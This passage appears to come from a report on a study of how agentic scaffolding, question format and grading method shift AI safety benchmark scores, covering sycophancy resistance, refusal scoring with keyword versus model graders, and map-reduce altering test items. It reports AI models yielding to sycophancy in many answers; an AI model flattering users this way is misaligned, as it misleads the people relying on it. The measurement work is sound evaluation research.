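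The study collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded answers, 2,000 were sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, included them and reported average resistance of 29.2%. The revised paper leaves Gemini out of the sycophancy results.

A smaller experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 70 sycophancy questions. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% in the multiple-choice version to 53.3% in the open-ended one, and the best model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus. However, software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model graded the open-ended ones, so the format and the scoring changed together. According to the forum post, lenient grading was an unlikely explanation because scores on two control tests did not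 rise. The conclusion in the paper is more cautious because each test had its own grading instructions and one control had only ten questions.

Gringras also scored 11,622 answers from a refusal benchmark with both a keyword rule and a model grader. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. On one measure for DeepSeek, it showed a fall of 14.2 points, while the model grader showed a rise of 3.6.

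A set-up can also change the test item. Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered average safety scores by 7.3 points, but it usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models, and none of it for Llama 4. A voice assistant that passes a summary of the user's speech to a text model could similarly alter a spoken test item.
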